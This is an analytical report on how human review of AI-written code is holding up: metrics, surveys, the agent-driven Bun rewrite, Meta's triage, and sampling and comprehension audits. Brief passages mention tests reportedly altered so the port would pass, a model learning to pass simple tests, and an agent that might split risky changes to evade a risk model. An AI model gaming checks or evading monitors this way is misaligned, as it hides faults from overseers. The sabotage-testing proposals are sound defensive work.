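Coverage counts a change as reviewed however little the reviewer did, so researchers also count comments. Two studies count them differently, and their findings seem to conflict. He and colleagues report more human comments per pull request on AI-written changes, while Bodkin and colleagues report fewer per thousand lines and find that this rate has roughly halved since early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues' monthly data allow both calculations for the same pull requests, all of them merged and reviewed by a person.

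| | Comments per pull request | Lines per pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces of AI, January–March 2024 | 1.45 | 366 | 3.96 |
| No traces of AI, April–June 2026 | 1.13 | 597 | 1.89 |
| Traces of AI, April–June 2026 | 1.18 | 758 | 1.55 |
| High-volume accounts, January–March 2024 | 0.42 | 228 | 1.84 |
| High-volume accounts, April–June 2026 | 0.42 | 667 | 0.63 |

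In spring 2026, pull requests with traces of AI received slightly more comments than other pull requests, but they were also 27% longer, so they received 18% fewer comments per line.

The table also shows why the number of comments per line has halved. For pull requests without traces of AI, about two-thirds of the fall comes from longer changes and one-third from fewer comments on each change. For the high-volume accounts, the entire fall comes from longer changes.

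Which rate matters depends on what the extra lines contain. Bodkin and colleagues count automatically generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers have good reason to skip, so the rate per line makes the decline in attention look worse than it is. But if every added line can contain a fault, a reviewer who leaves one comment per 758 lines has probably examined each line less closely than one who leaves one per 366. Comments can also become rarer for harmless reasons, such as when an AI reviewer has already pointed out the spelling mistakes.

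The number of comments per pull request can be a misleading measure of human review. At He and colleagues' company, the average number of human comments rose after the June 2025 announcement, but the share of pull requests with a commented human review fell. A few changes may have attracted long discussions, or people may have been writing to AI reviewers and agents, as they often did in Duma and colleagues' data.

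### Why reverts can stay flat while quality falls

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, whereas engineers might be expected to undo more changes if less human review let more faults through. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only a little, from 91% to 85%.

This counts against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. We would also see this if human review had rarely prevented serious faults in the changes that now go without it. But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides undoing the change is the best remedy. Suppose 2% of changes do harm, and engineers notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If the harmful share doubles to 4%, and engineers who read less of the code notice and revert only a quarter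 of those changes, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of all changes that are harmful and remain in place has tripled from 1% to 3%.

Engineers can also fix a fault without reverting the change that caused it. Fixing the shop's delivery mistake takes one extra character, so nobody would undo the whole change. Nobody would fix the mistake if the customers who overpaid by £4.99 never complained.

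He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised the number of reverts per developer 1.4-fold, new features 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. There were about 50 bug fixes for every 100 new features at the start, so these estimates imply an increase to about 62. The extra fixes could be repairing old faults, which would be good news, or new ones that AI introduced. The researchers can't tell which without the company's bug reports. Some of the increase may not be real, because the researchers sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI writes more standardised titles than people do.

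They therefore checked whether developers had to fix AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week of an AI-written merge, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other merges. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so developers seem to have been busier in general. The test is crude, because nearly half of all merges were followed by a bug fix from the same author within the week, and the researchers couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files.

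They also found that AI-written pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the announcement. This means developers seldom used AI to undo a change, or seldom labelled the AI's involvement when they did. The figure doesn't measure how often developers had to undo changes that AI had written.

Most evidence covering many companies comes from vendors. Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, has announced a preliminary paper by two Harvard economists based on its data from 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to the announcement, AI speeds up coding and doesn't seem to reduce code quality, but it hasn't yet improved business results. The sample is far larger than He and colleagues', and a problem confined to one unusual firm would affect the results less.

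But these data come from a vendor, Jellyfish, whose customers pay to have their engineers' output measured, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. Any measure of quality in the data can also cover only the faults that were recorded. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, a post by Chen and Stratton on the vendor's blog, describes a dispute that matters more for reviewers. Supporters of the tools expect engineers to have more time for difficult work, while critics think firms will simply demand more code. The company in the study by He and colleagues did demand more, and its reviewers' commented reviews didn't keep up.

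### Hidden AI use and unread code

Researchers often can't tell AI-written code from human-written code, though comparisons between the two depend on it. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of the pull requests opened in spring 2026. This is a minimum, because they had to rely on signs such as a line in the commit message or an agent's username. OpenAI's command-line coding agent leaves no such line by default, and the common practice of combining all of a change's commits into one when merging can erase the line.

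Even a company with full access to its own systems misses some AI use. In He and colleagues' tool logs, 113 developers appeared never to have used AI, but 36 of them had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Counting AI-written code as human-written makes the two kinds of code look more alike than they are. This may be one reason why comments per line fell so far on pull requests without traces of AI. The small differences in review coverage on GitHub could also be underestimates for this reason.

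The people and projects in these records also chose whether to use AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than other developers before they started using it. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own earlier output, which works reasonably well for measuring how much people produced. They couldn't do the same for review coverage because they had only one company and one trend. Coverage fell as AI use rose, but the company was changing its review rules in the same months, and another firm with the same tools might have kept a human reviewer on every change.

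Bodkin and colleagues selected their organisations partly by whether AI use was visible in the records. Projects that use AI openly may review code differently from those that hide or ban it.

Logs don't record whether anyone understood the code. Bodkin and colleagues, who want auditors to test engineers' understanding directly, treat review comments as a rough proxy for attention and warn that stable figures don't prove good comprehension. Review times don't show whether anyone understood the code either. A reviewer who approved a pull request after six hours may have studied it the whole time, or may have read it for ten seconds after it sat in a queue. When an author merges a pull request alone after five minutes, they may have already spent all morning checking the code, or nobody may have read it.

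## What reviewers report, and accounts of very large changes

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask reviewers whether they understood a change and, if they didn't, why they approved it. The answers are good evidence of what the work is like and of the reasons reviewers give, but weaker evidence of how well they review, because they can't report faults they didn't notice.

### From details to design

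Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied reviewers at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had very heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. About 9% of those invited, or 2,590 people, replied. Newman did the work as an intern at Microsoft, where the other three authors work.

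The survey divided its questions among respondents, and 322 people answered the one on how their role had changed. Of these, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees gave two different reasons for the shift, and the 71% includes reviewers of both kinds. One reason is that AI tools now clear up many small faults before a person looks, which frees the reviewer to think about design. The other is that there is more code than anyone can read closely, so reviewers have to skip the details.

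Some of the design work has also moved into review. In the same survey, 44% of respondents said authors now discuss designs with them less before submission, and 20% disagreed. (The paper's text gives 56% and 15%, apparently the figures for another question.) An author can have an agent build a design to see how it works, so the reviewer may see the idea and the finished code at the same time.

For the online shop's delivery change, a reviewer who thinks about intent is more likely to ask about vouchers, but may be less likely to notice that the code checks for "more than £50". If they miss it, they would depend on a test or an AI reviewer to catch it.

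### Authors who can't explain their code

The survey also asked whether particular problems had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
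| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

About a quarter of respondents said that, at least half the time, authors couldn't explain a change. One interviewee had asked authors why they did something, and they replied that the AI did it and they had left it like that. Another had tried to coach an author's agent through review comments while the author merely passed messages along, but the agent couldn't do the job.

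Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but the colleague's record is weak evidence about code they may not have read. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as they would an intern's. Another recalled an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team realised only after merging it.

The last two rows of the table show improvements in the survey, but interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and that AI-written descriptions left out the reason for a change. Newman and colleagues note that they chose interviewees for their heavy review loads, and that some worked on old codebases where AI tools do badly. The survey is the better guide to the typical reviewer, but the people who do most of the reviewing may have a worse experience, which a random sample would partly hide.

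### AI reviewers and the backlog

At this company, 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. Of those asked, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made them worse. For speed, 68% thought it had helped and 11% thought it had slowed them down.

Yet people who used AI for review, or saw more of its comments, did not report less difficulty keeping up. Those who had used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty. Overall, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, and 22% said it had become easier.

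These answers are compatible if overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. If a tool helps an overloaded reviewer get back to an average level of difficulty, a survey taken afterwards will show no benefit. The result therefore doesn't show that AI review is useless, but it does suggest that an AI reviewer alone won't clear the backlog, because this company has already adopted AI review almost everywhere and still has one.

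When they had relied on AI, 46% of the respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. The worry is reasonable, because the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment concentrated on the lines an AI review had flagged. Respondents had found ways to make AI comments more accurate and less wordy, but Newman and colleagues report no strategy against over-reliance.

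Asked which changes in working practice had helped most, respondents most often chose an expectation that authors review their own code before submitting it (27%) and more context on what the author intended (26%). Both move work from the reviewer to the author, which may explain why reviewers like them, but nobody measured whether they reduce faults.

### What reviewers want before they approve

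A submitter who hasn't checked or explained an agent's code leaves that work to the reviewer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this "reviewability debt" and surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about it. Even a correct change can carry this debt. If the submitter describes a delivery change only as "improve shipping logic", the reviewer has to find out what the owners wanted before judging whether the code does it.

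About 65% of respondents said that a vague or generic AI-generated description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. Before starting a review, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% used the same criteria for starting a review regardless of who or what had written the code. Some had also stopped using reviews to teach contributors. One respondent no longer wrote long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, and first asked newcomers to show that they understood their change.

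Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked what evidence reviewers need. The two papers' samples match in size, nationality and experience, so they are evidently the same people, and the papers should count as one survey. The table combines their main comparisons.

| | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to accept without further explanation if automated checks pass: | | |
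| – simple cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| – reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| – security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Main reason to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Main reason to approve: reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block the change if one part can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The largest gap concerns reorganised code, where the author promises that nothing else has changed. Tests can support that promise only for the behaviour they cover, and reviewers seem to rely on trust in the author for the rest. Without that trust, they want to work through the important cases themselves. Of the evidence on the list, this probably takes the most work to get, and reviewers want it for the kind of code that is growing fastest.

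The figures may exaggerate the difference. The question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps in willingness to accept as upper limits on the effect of authorship. People may also be less strict in practice than in a questionnaire, so the survey is better evidence of the standard reviewers think they should meet than of what they do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of approvals without comment nearly tripled as AI-written code grew.

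### How closely people say they read

*AI Code Review Report 2026*, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the engineering publication LeadDev, asked more directly about understanding. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before it is merged. However, 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

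In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach customers. Organisations that don't track these defects would find it hard to tell whether their reviews had become worse.

A company that sells AI review has an interest in reporting a shortage of review capacity, but a separate survey had a similar result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 21% relied on another developer to review agent-written code, while 63% compared the output with the requirements.

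Scientists who write their own programs have even less support. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, each describing one task and how the researcher had judged the AI's code. Just over half mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. These are minimum figures, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what respondents wrote down and treated "I tested it" as running the program by hand.

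Running a program is weak evidence that it is correct when nobody knows what the answer should be, which is common in research. A data analysis will stop if a column name is misspelt, but it will still produce a plausible chart if it silently drops a tenth of the patients. O'Brien and colleagues found that scientists' confidence in their checking was associated with how much they trusted the tool and themselves, and had no reliable connection with the checks they reported. A laboratory head who asks whether code was checked will therefore learn little from how confident the answer is.

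### Deciding not to read the code

Some experienced engineers have deliberately stopped reading most of their agents' code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares the published accounts of several well-known developers. Peter Steinberger tests the results by hand and has agents review the code, but reads little of it himself. Armin Ronacher also uses an AI reviewer, but he still reviews the code himself and sets explicit conditions that the code must always satisfy. Both are skilled programmers describing work they chose to publicise, so their accounts can't show which approach lets more faults through.

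Companies and projects disagree just as sharply. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite OpenAI as having built software with little or no human involvement, but they cite guidelines from the Linux distribution Debian and the security organisation OWASP that require human review of every change. Human review can still stop harmful code, as it did in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute when an open-source maintainer rejected an agent's submission.

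### A million lines in eleven days

One of the largest changes merged this way comes from Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, which Anthropic bought in December 2025 and uses in its coding agent, Claude Code. Bun was written in Zig, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

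The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would need a year to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to another language. He gave the job to Claude instead. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that about 64 instances working in parallel wrote more than a million lines in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model.

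A person would have to read more than one line every second, day and night, to read a million lines in 11 days. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner asks how anyone could review such a change, and gives reasons besides review for confidence in it. The table lists the main checks that he and others describe.

| Check | Who or what did it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test suite with a million assertions | Automated | Behaviour that no test covers |
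| Adversarial code review | Presumably other Claude instances | Faults that the author and reviewer both overlook |
| Rust's compiler | Automated | Errors of logic, and memory errors in code marked "unsafe" |
| Reading the agents' output as they worked | Sumner | Most individual faults in the code |

Sumner mostly supervised the process and relied on the other checks to catch errors in individual lines. When he saw a problem in the output, he told Claude to change the procedure the agents were following. If an agent kept mistranslating one kind of loop, for example, a corrected procedure could fix hundreds of cases that a line-by-line reviewer would have to find separately. But this works only for problems that show up in the output he happened to read.

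A port suits this treatment unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, a reference that an agent writing a new feature doesn't have. People had built up the tests before any agent started the translation, and because the tests didn't depend on the programming language, they could run against both versions. Sumner also saw how closely the new code matched the old. If an agent ported the shop's billing code, nobody would need to decide how vouchers should work, because the new code should do whatever the old code did.

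The compiler helped less than the choice of Rust suggests. OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* described the first merged version as a direct translation that kept the old architecture and data structures. It also contained many "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's memory checks. A faithful translation also keeps the original's design faults. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) says the Zig team had long been horrified by the quality of Bun's code, though he isn't a neutral judge, because he created Zig, the language Bun had just abandoned.

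### What happened after the merge

Early results in production were good. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, that it starts 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own installation, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version. Serious and frequent crashes would have been hard to hide in such a widely used product. But one product uses only some of Bun's features, and Anthropic controls both programs, so it could work around faults that other users would run into.

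There is little evidence about new faults. In May, Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported that users were filing bugs that the Zig version didn't have, and that critics complained someone had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. It gives no examples or numbers. If the critics are right, the changes weaken the most important check on the port, though there can be good reasons to change a test, and the developers said they had repaired several unreliable ones. The Decoder reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs, but that doesn't show how many new ones it introduced.

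Other users had to wait for the stable release, which Sumner had announced for 7 July. It still hadn't appeared by 17 August, the last date in Piirainen's critical post *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, although a preview version was available. The delay could mean that the port needed a lot of repair, or that the team kept adding to the release, since Bun's account claimed in late July that it fixed more than 3,000 issues. Someone could test whether the port is more reliable than the original by running both versions on the same programs and counting the failures.

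The case shows that agents can translate half a million lines of code well enough for a company to ship the result within weeks, without anyone reading all of it. It doesn't show how often such a project would succeed, because Sumner knew the old code better than anyone, had an exceptional test suite, and didn't have to pay for the model. He also might not have written about the port if it had failed, since he first saw it as an experiment and didn't expect it to work.

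Since the merge, the agents have moved from translating code to ordinary development. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, about 67 more a day. By August, according to Piirainen, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, and in one month the bot had made 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes) to Sumner's 790. Sumner wrote that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". During the port, reviewers could compare the agents' work with the old program, but many of these later changes are meant to alter what Bun does, so the old program no longer shows whether they are correct.

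## Auditing by sample: triage and tests of understanding

No human team could read thousands of agent-written pull requests as closely as code review requires. People who accept this limit have proposed that teams either sort changes by risk and read only the risky ones, or examine a small sample closely and use the results to judge the rest.

### Sorting changes by risk

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper about regulated industries, rejects both having people review everything at the old pace and having them review nothing. The first uses up the time that agents save, and the second leaves a regulated company unable to show that anyone oversaw its most important code. The paper instead borrows an approach from the car industry, which defines six levels of driving automation and asks which level suits which conditions.

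How much of the code someone needs to understand can depend on what it is for. One practitioner in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that nobody may need to understand a short-lived prototype line by line, but that someone must understand every statement in a database migration, which restructures stored data. Another settled for "operational explainability", meaning logs and other tools that let people work out on demand what a system did. Such tools would help engineers trace the online shop's wrong delivery charges after a complaint, but they would not stop a migration from deleting customers' addresses.

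Meta's RADAR system sorts changes this way on a large scale, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied had only begun to auto-approve some changes. Adams and colleagues describe four main routes.

| Kind of change | Checks on the individual change | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a fixed script that Meta has approved | No AI review, because Meta has already vetted the script | None |
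| Routine job by an approved AI agent | Fixed rules, risk model and AI reviewer | None, but a person can object during a set delay |
| Engineer's change with very low risk | The same, usually with a stricter risk limit | After the merge, or none if the change meets further criteria |
| Change that fails a check | The check it failed | Before the merge |

An agent's job qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected its changes. Meta also limits how many changes each job can merge per day, with a cap of 2,000 for the most trusted jobs.

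In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners were also more cautious about AI-written changes in other kinds of work, after the changes had passed the automated checks. For documentation, 85.4% would accept a person's change and 66.9% would accept an AI's. The figures were 79.5% and 61.5% for new tests, and 23.0% and 12.1% for performance improvements.

Meta's AI reviewer classifies adding tests as a safe edit, but nearly four in ten of these practitioners were not ready to accept AI-written tests on passing checks alone. Their caution is reasonable, because a bad test can let through a later change that breaks the product, even though the test can't break it directly. Meta guards against part of this danger by excluding agent jobs with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure unsupervised.

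### When a model sets the risk label

Under triage, a change can be wrongly approved before any person sees it, because a model has labelled it low-risk. The shop's delivery change could easily get that label, since it is one short line and passes both tests.

Meta's risk model mainly predicts incidents in the live product. A £4.99 overcharge sets off no alarm, so a model trained to predict incidents is unlikely to rate such a fault as risky. The risk limits are also relative. A limit of 50% admits the half of all changes that the model rates safest, however risky those changes are. If Meta recalculates the ranking as new changes arrive, and every change becomes twice as risky, half of them will still qualify.

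A clean record can be luck. If one of an agent's jobs causes an incident once in every 1,000 changes, it has an 82% chance of causing none in 200. The job's record may even improve when people stop reading the changes, because nobody notices the less obvious faults.

These problems matter more when fewer independent checks remain. One part of Meta has in effect switched off the risk score for changes by bots and relies on the AI reviewer, which may misread a requirement the same way the bot did. If developers rewarded an agent for getting its work merged quickly, it might also learn which changes get low risk scores and split one risky change into ten that look harmless, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass simple tests. Adams and colleagues do not report any such behavior at Meta.

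Triage still makes sense where mistakes do little harm, and Yang and colleagues would allow AI review without human review only for narrow, low-harm changes. But people who read only the changes labelled risky will never find the risky ones mislabelled as safe, so someone also has to read a random sample of the changes labelled safe.

### How many audits a sample needs

Suppose that a share *f* of the work would fail a close examination, and auditors pick *n* pieces at random. Each piece has a 1 − f chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. For the auditors to find at least one failure with probability *d*, they need 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ to be at least d. Solving for n gives

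n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first two rows of the table match figures that Bodkin and colleagues give for their proposed audits, and the last applies the same formula to a rarer fault.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits needed for a 99% chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 25% | 17 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The total amount of work doesn't appear in the formula, so seventeen audits are about as informative for 100,000 pieces of work as for 1,000. This makes sampling attractive when output grows much faster than the number of reviewers.

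Sampling is much less useful for finding rare faults. If one change in 1,000 contains a severe fault, 100,000 changes contain about 100 of them, and auditing 4,603 changes at random would find only about five. Random audits can reveal that engineers no longer understand a quarter of the changes they merge, but are very unlikely to catch a single hidden backdoor.

A clean result also does not rule out a lower failure rate. If 5% of the work would fail, 17 audits would still find nothing 42% of the time. The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only half, they would need 182 audits at the 5% failure rate instead of 90.

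To find rarer problems, auditors have to look where they expect trouble. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors choose some work at random and some because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments per line have fallen. They recommend reporting results for the two groups separately, because including the suspicious work would exaggerate the failure rate for the whole organisation.

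### What a reviewer should still understand

Auditors can look for faults in the sampled code or check whether the people responsible for it understand it. The second approach needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee AI work in a particular role.

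The threshold has three parts, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A reviewer must be able to challenge an output that sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and ask someone else. For the delivery change, the reviewer might try an order of exactly £50, explain unaided how the shop calculates a bill, and ask the owners about vouchers before approving anything.

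Lin and colleagues suggest testing these abilities without AI help. An engineer might explain which conditions the code must always satisfy, diagnose a planted bug, or trace the cause of a past incident. One sign that a team has fallen below the threshold is that its engineers can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI.

The proposal gives no pass mark. Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly below the threshold, but they present no experiment showing this in software teams. If oversight declines gradually instead, choosing a pass mark means deciding how much risk to accept.

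Some open-source projects already require contributors to have a minimum understanding of their code. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 88 of 118 project policies on AI require a human in the loop, on the grounds that contributors should understand their code and be able to explain it. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), the compiler project LLVM goes further by requiring contributors to answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI. The paper describes this as stricter than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems but does not require them to demonstrate their understanding. LLVM's rule is hard to enforce, though, because a reviewer can't see in a written discussion whether the contributor asked a model for the answer.

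### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues would ask such questions face to face, and hold back software when nobody can answer them. They designed their comprehension audits for leading AI laboratories. The unit they audit is a "contribution", such as a new way of training a model, which may consist of hundreds of commits spread over many pull requests. An audit runs as follows:

1. Independent auditors work inside the laboratory for months. They learn its systems and follow its plans, experiments and code.
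2. They choose a contribution and study it without telling the people responsible.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that contributors can't catch up on work they don't understand.
4. For perhaps ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the contribution.
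5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure.
6. After a failure, the laboratory pauses every release that depends on the contribution until the team has closed the gap. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force meanwhile. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

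Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the industry as a whole can't. Someone on the team must know the answer to each important question, but different people can cover different questions.

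The paper illustrates the grading with two fictional cases, which a model drafted and the researchers edited. In one, a team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says the program excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody in the room knows whether one has. The team fails, although people had reviewed every pull request and the automated checks had passed.

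In the other case, an engineer can't say why a test result jumped by six points, or justify leaving it out. But the engineer knows what happened, lists the plausible causes and has recorded the decision to move on. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous.

An audit can therefore pass work that is wrong. A team might understand exactly how the delivery code behaves but mistakenly believe that the owners meant "more than £50". That team could pass too, unless the auditors compared the code with the original request.

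### Cost, cramming and blame

For a pilot, Bodkin and colleagues propose 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if one contribution in ten would fail. They estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting onboarding and system access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, a workload that a leading laboratory could staff. At the same rate, the 4,603 audits needed to find a one-in-a-thousand problem would occupy more than a hundred people for a year. The researchers concede that the method may be hard to extend to other organisations because it needs scarce experts.

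Contributors might cram once they know about the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unscripted follow-up questions to expose this. Those measures should work against memorised answers, but an AI tutor could teach a capable engineer a good deal in a day or two. The team would then understand the audited work by the meeting without having read the rest.

Auditors may have reasons to be lenient. An internal auditor can come under pressure to save a launch date, and an outside firm may depend on the laboratory for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a separate board oversee the auditors, and they consider mandatory external audits, in which the laboratory can't choose its auditor, a strong safeguard. They admit that the few firms with the right expertise currently depend on laboratories' voluntary cooperation, which puts their independence in doubt. Anthropic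 and OpenAI have both agreed to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, but neither commitment includes tests of understanding.

The audits could also make scapegoats of engineers whose employer gave them no time to read. Bodkin and colleagues answer that responsibility is collective, that audit results must not affect anyone's performance review, and that managers and executives are accountable for the repairs. These rules give engineers formal protection, but colleagues will still know whose answers delayed a release. It would help to adopt Lin and colleagues' proposal that if a job is set up so that nobody could verify the AI's work, responsibility should move to whoever set it up that way. They also warn that where an organisation rewards speed, checks of understanding turn into box-ticking.

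Nobody knows yet how well these safeguards would work. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no real-world experience of the audits, and no pilot appears to have been published. They add that if a pilot found no gaps, it could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audit couldn't detect a lack of understanding. To help tell which, auditors could also question engineers about code they had never worked on, and if those engineers passed, the audit would be flawed.

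### Whether accountability makes people check

Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful even with work that auditors don't select. They base this on aviation research. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments in which students and commercial pilots did simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

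But careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. A fuller report of what appears to be the experiment with pilots supports this doubt. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were, performance did not change significantly. They found a difference only when they later compared pilots who reported feeling accountable with those who didn't. So having an audit programme may not be enough to change behaviour, though the threat of a blocked release is probably a stronger incentive than anything in a simulator.

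Mosier and colleagues report that pilots in the experiment also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for comprehension audits, which ask people what they understood when they approved the work. An honest engineer may remember checking a file they never opened, so auditors need records from the time of the approval as well as the engineer's answers.

### Tracing the faults that got through

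None of this shows whether teams that understand their code release fewer faults. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting some of the missing evidence through "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company would track a random selection of AI-written pull requests and record what kind of human review each received, how much AI helped with that review, what faults people found, how severe they were and when they were found. It could then compare the share of faulty changes, and how long the faults took to find, under different levels of review.

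As with Meta's figures for RADAR, triage would make this comparison unfair to human reviewers because they get the riskier changes. To avoid this, the company would have to give them a random share of the low-risk changes too. It would still miss faults that nobody had noticed, and Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

Chan and colleagues expect this to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. They also consider its results sensitive, because the results could reveal weaknesses in a company's oversight. Bodkin and colleagues object that the results arrive late and don't show when to stop. That is true, but a company that ran both could check whether contributions that pass an audit turn out to have fewer faults than those that fail.

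Retrospectives and random audits will include too few rare, severe faults to measure how well reviewers catch them. For deliberate sabotage, Chan and colleagues propose a separate test. A company instructs an AI system to plant backdoors or spoil experiments in a closed copy of its working environment, then counts how many attempts the company's checks catch. The company would learn more about its checks from twenty planted backdoors than from thousands of ordinary changes that might contain none. The test can't measure how often an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to, and a closed copy may differ from real work in ways that affect the result.
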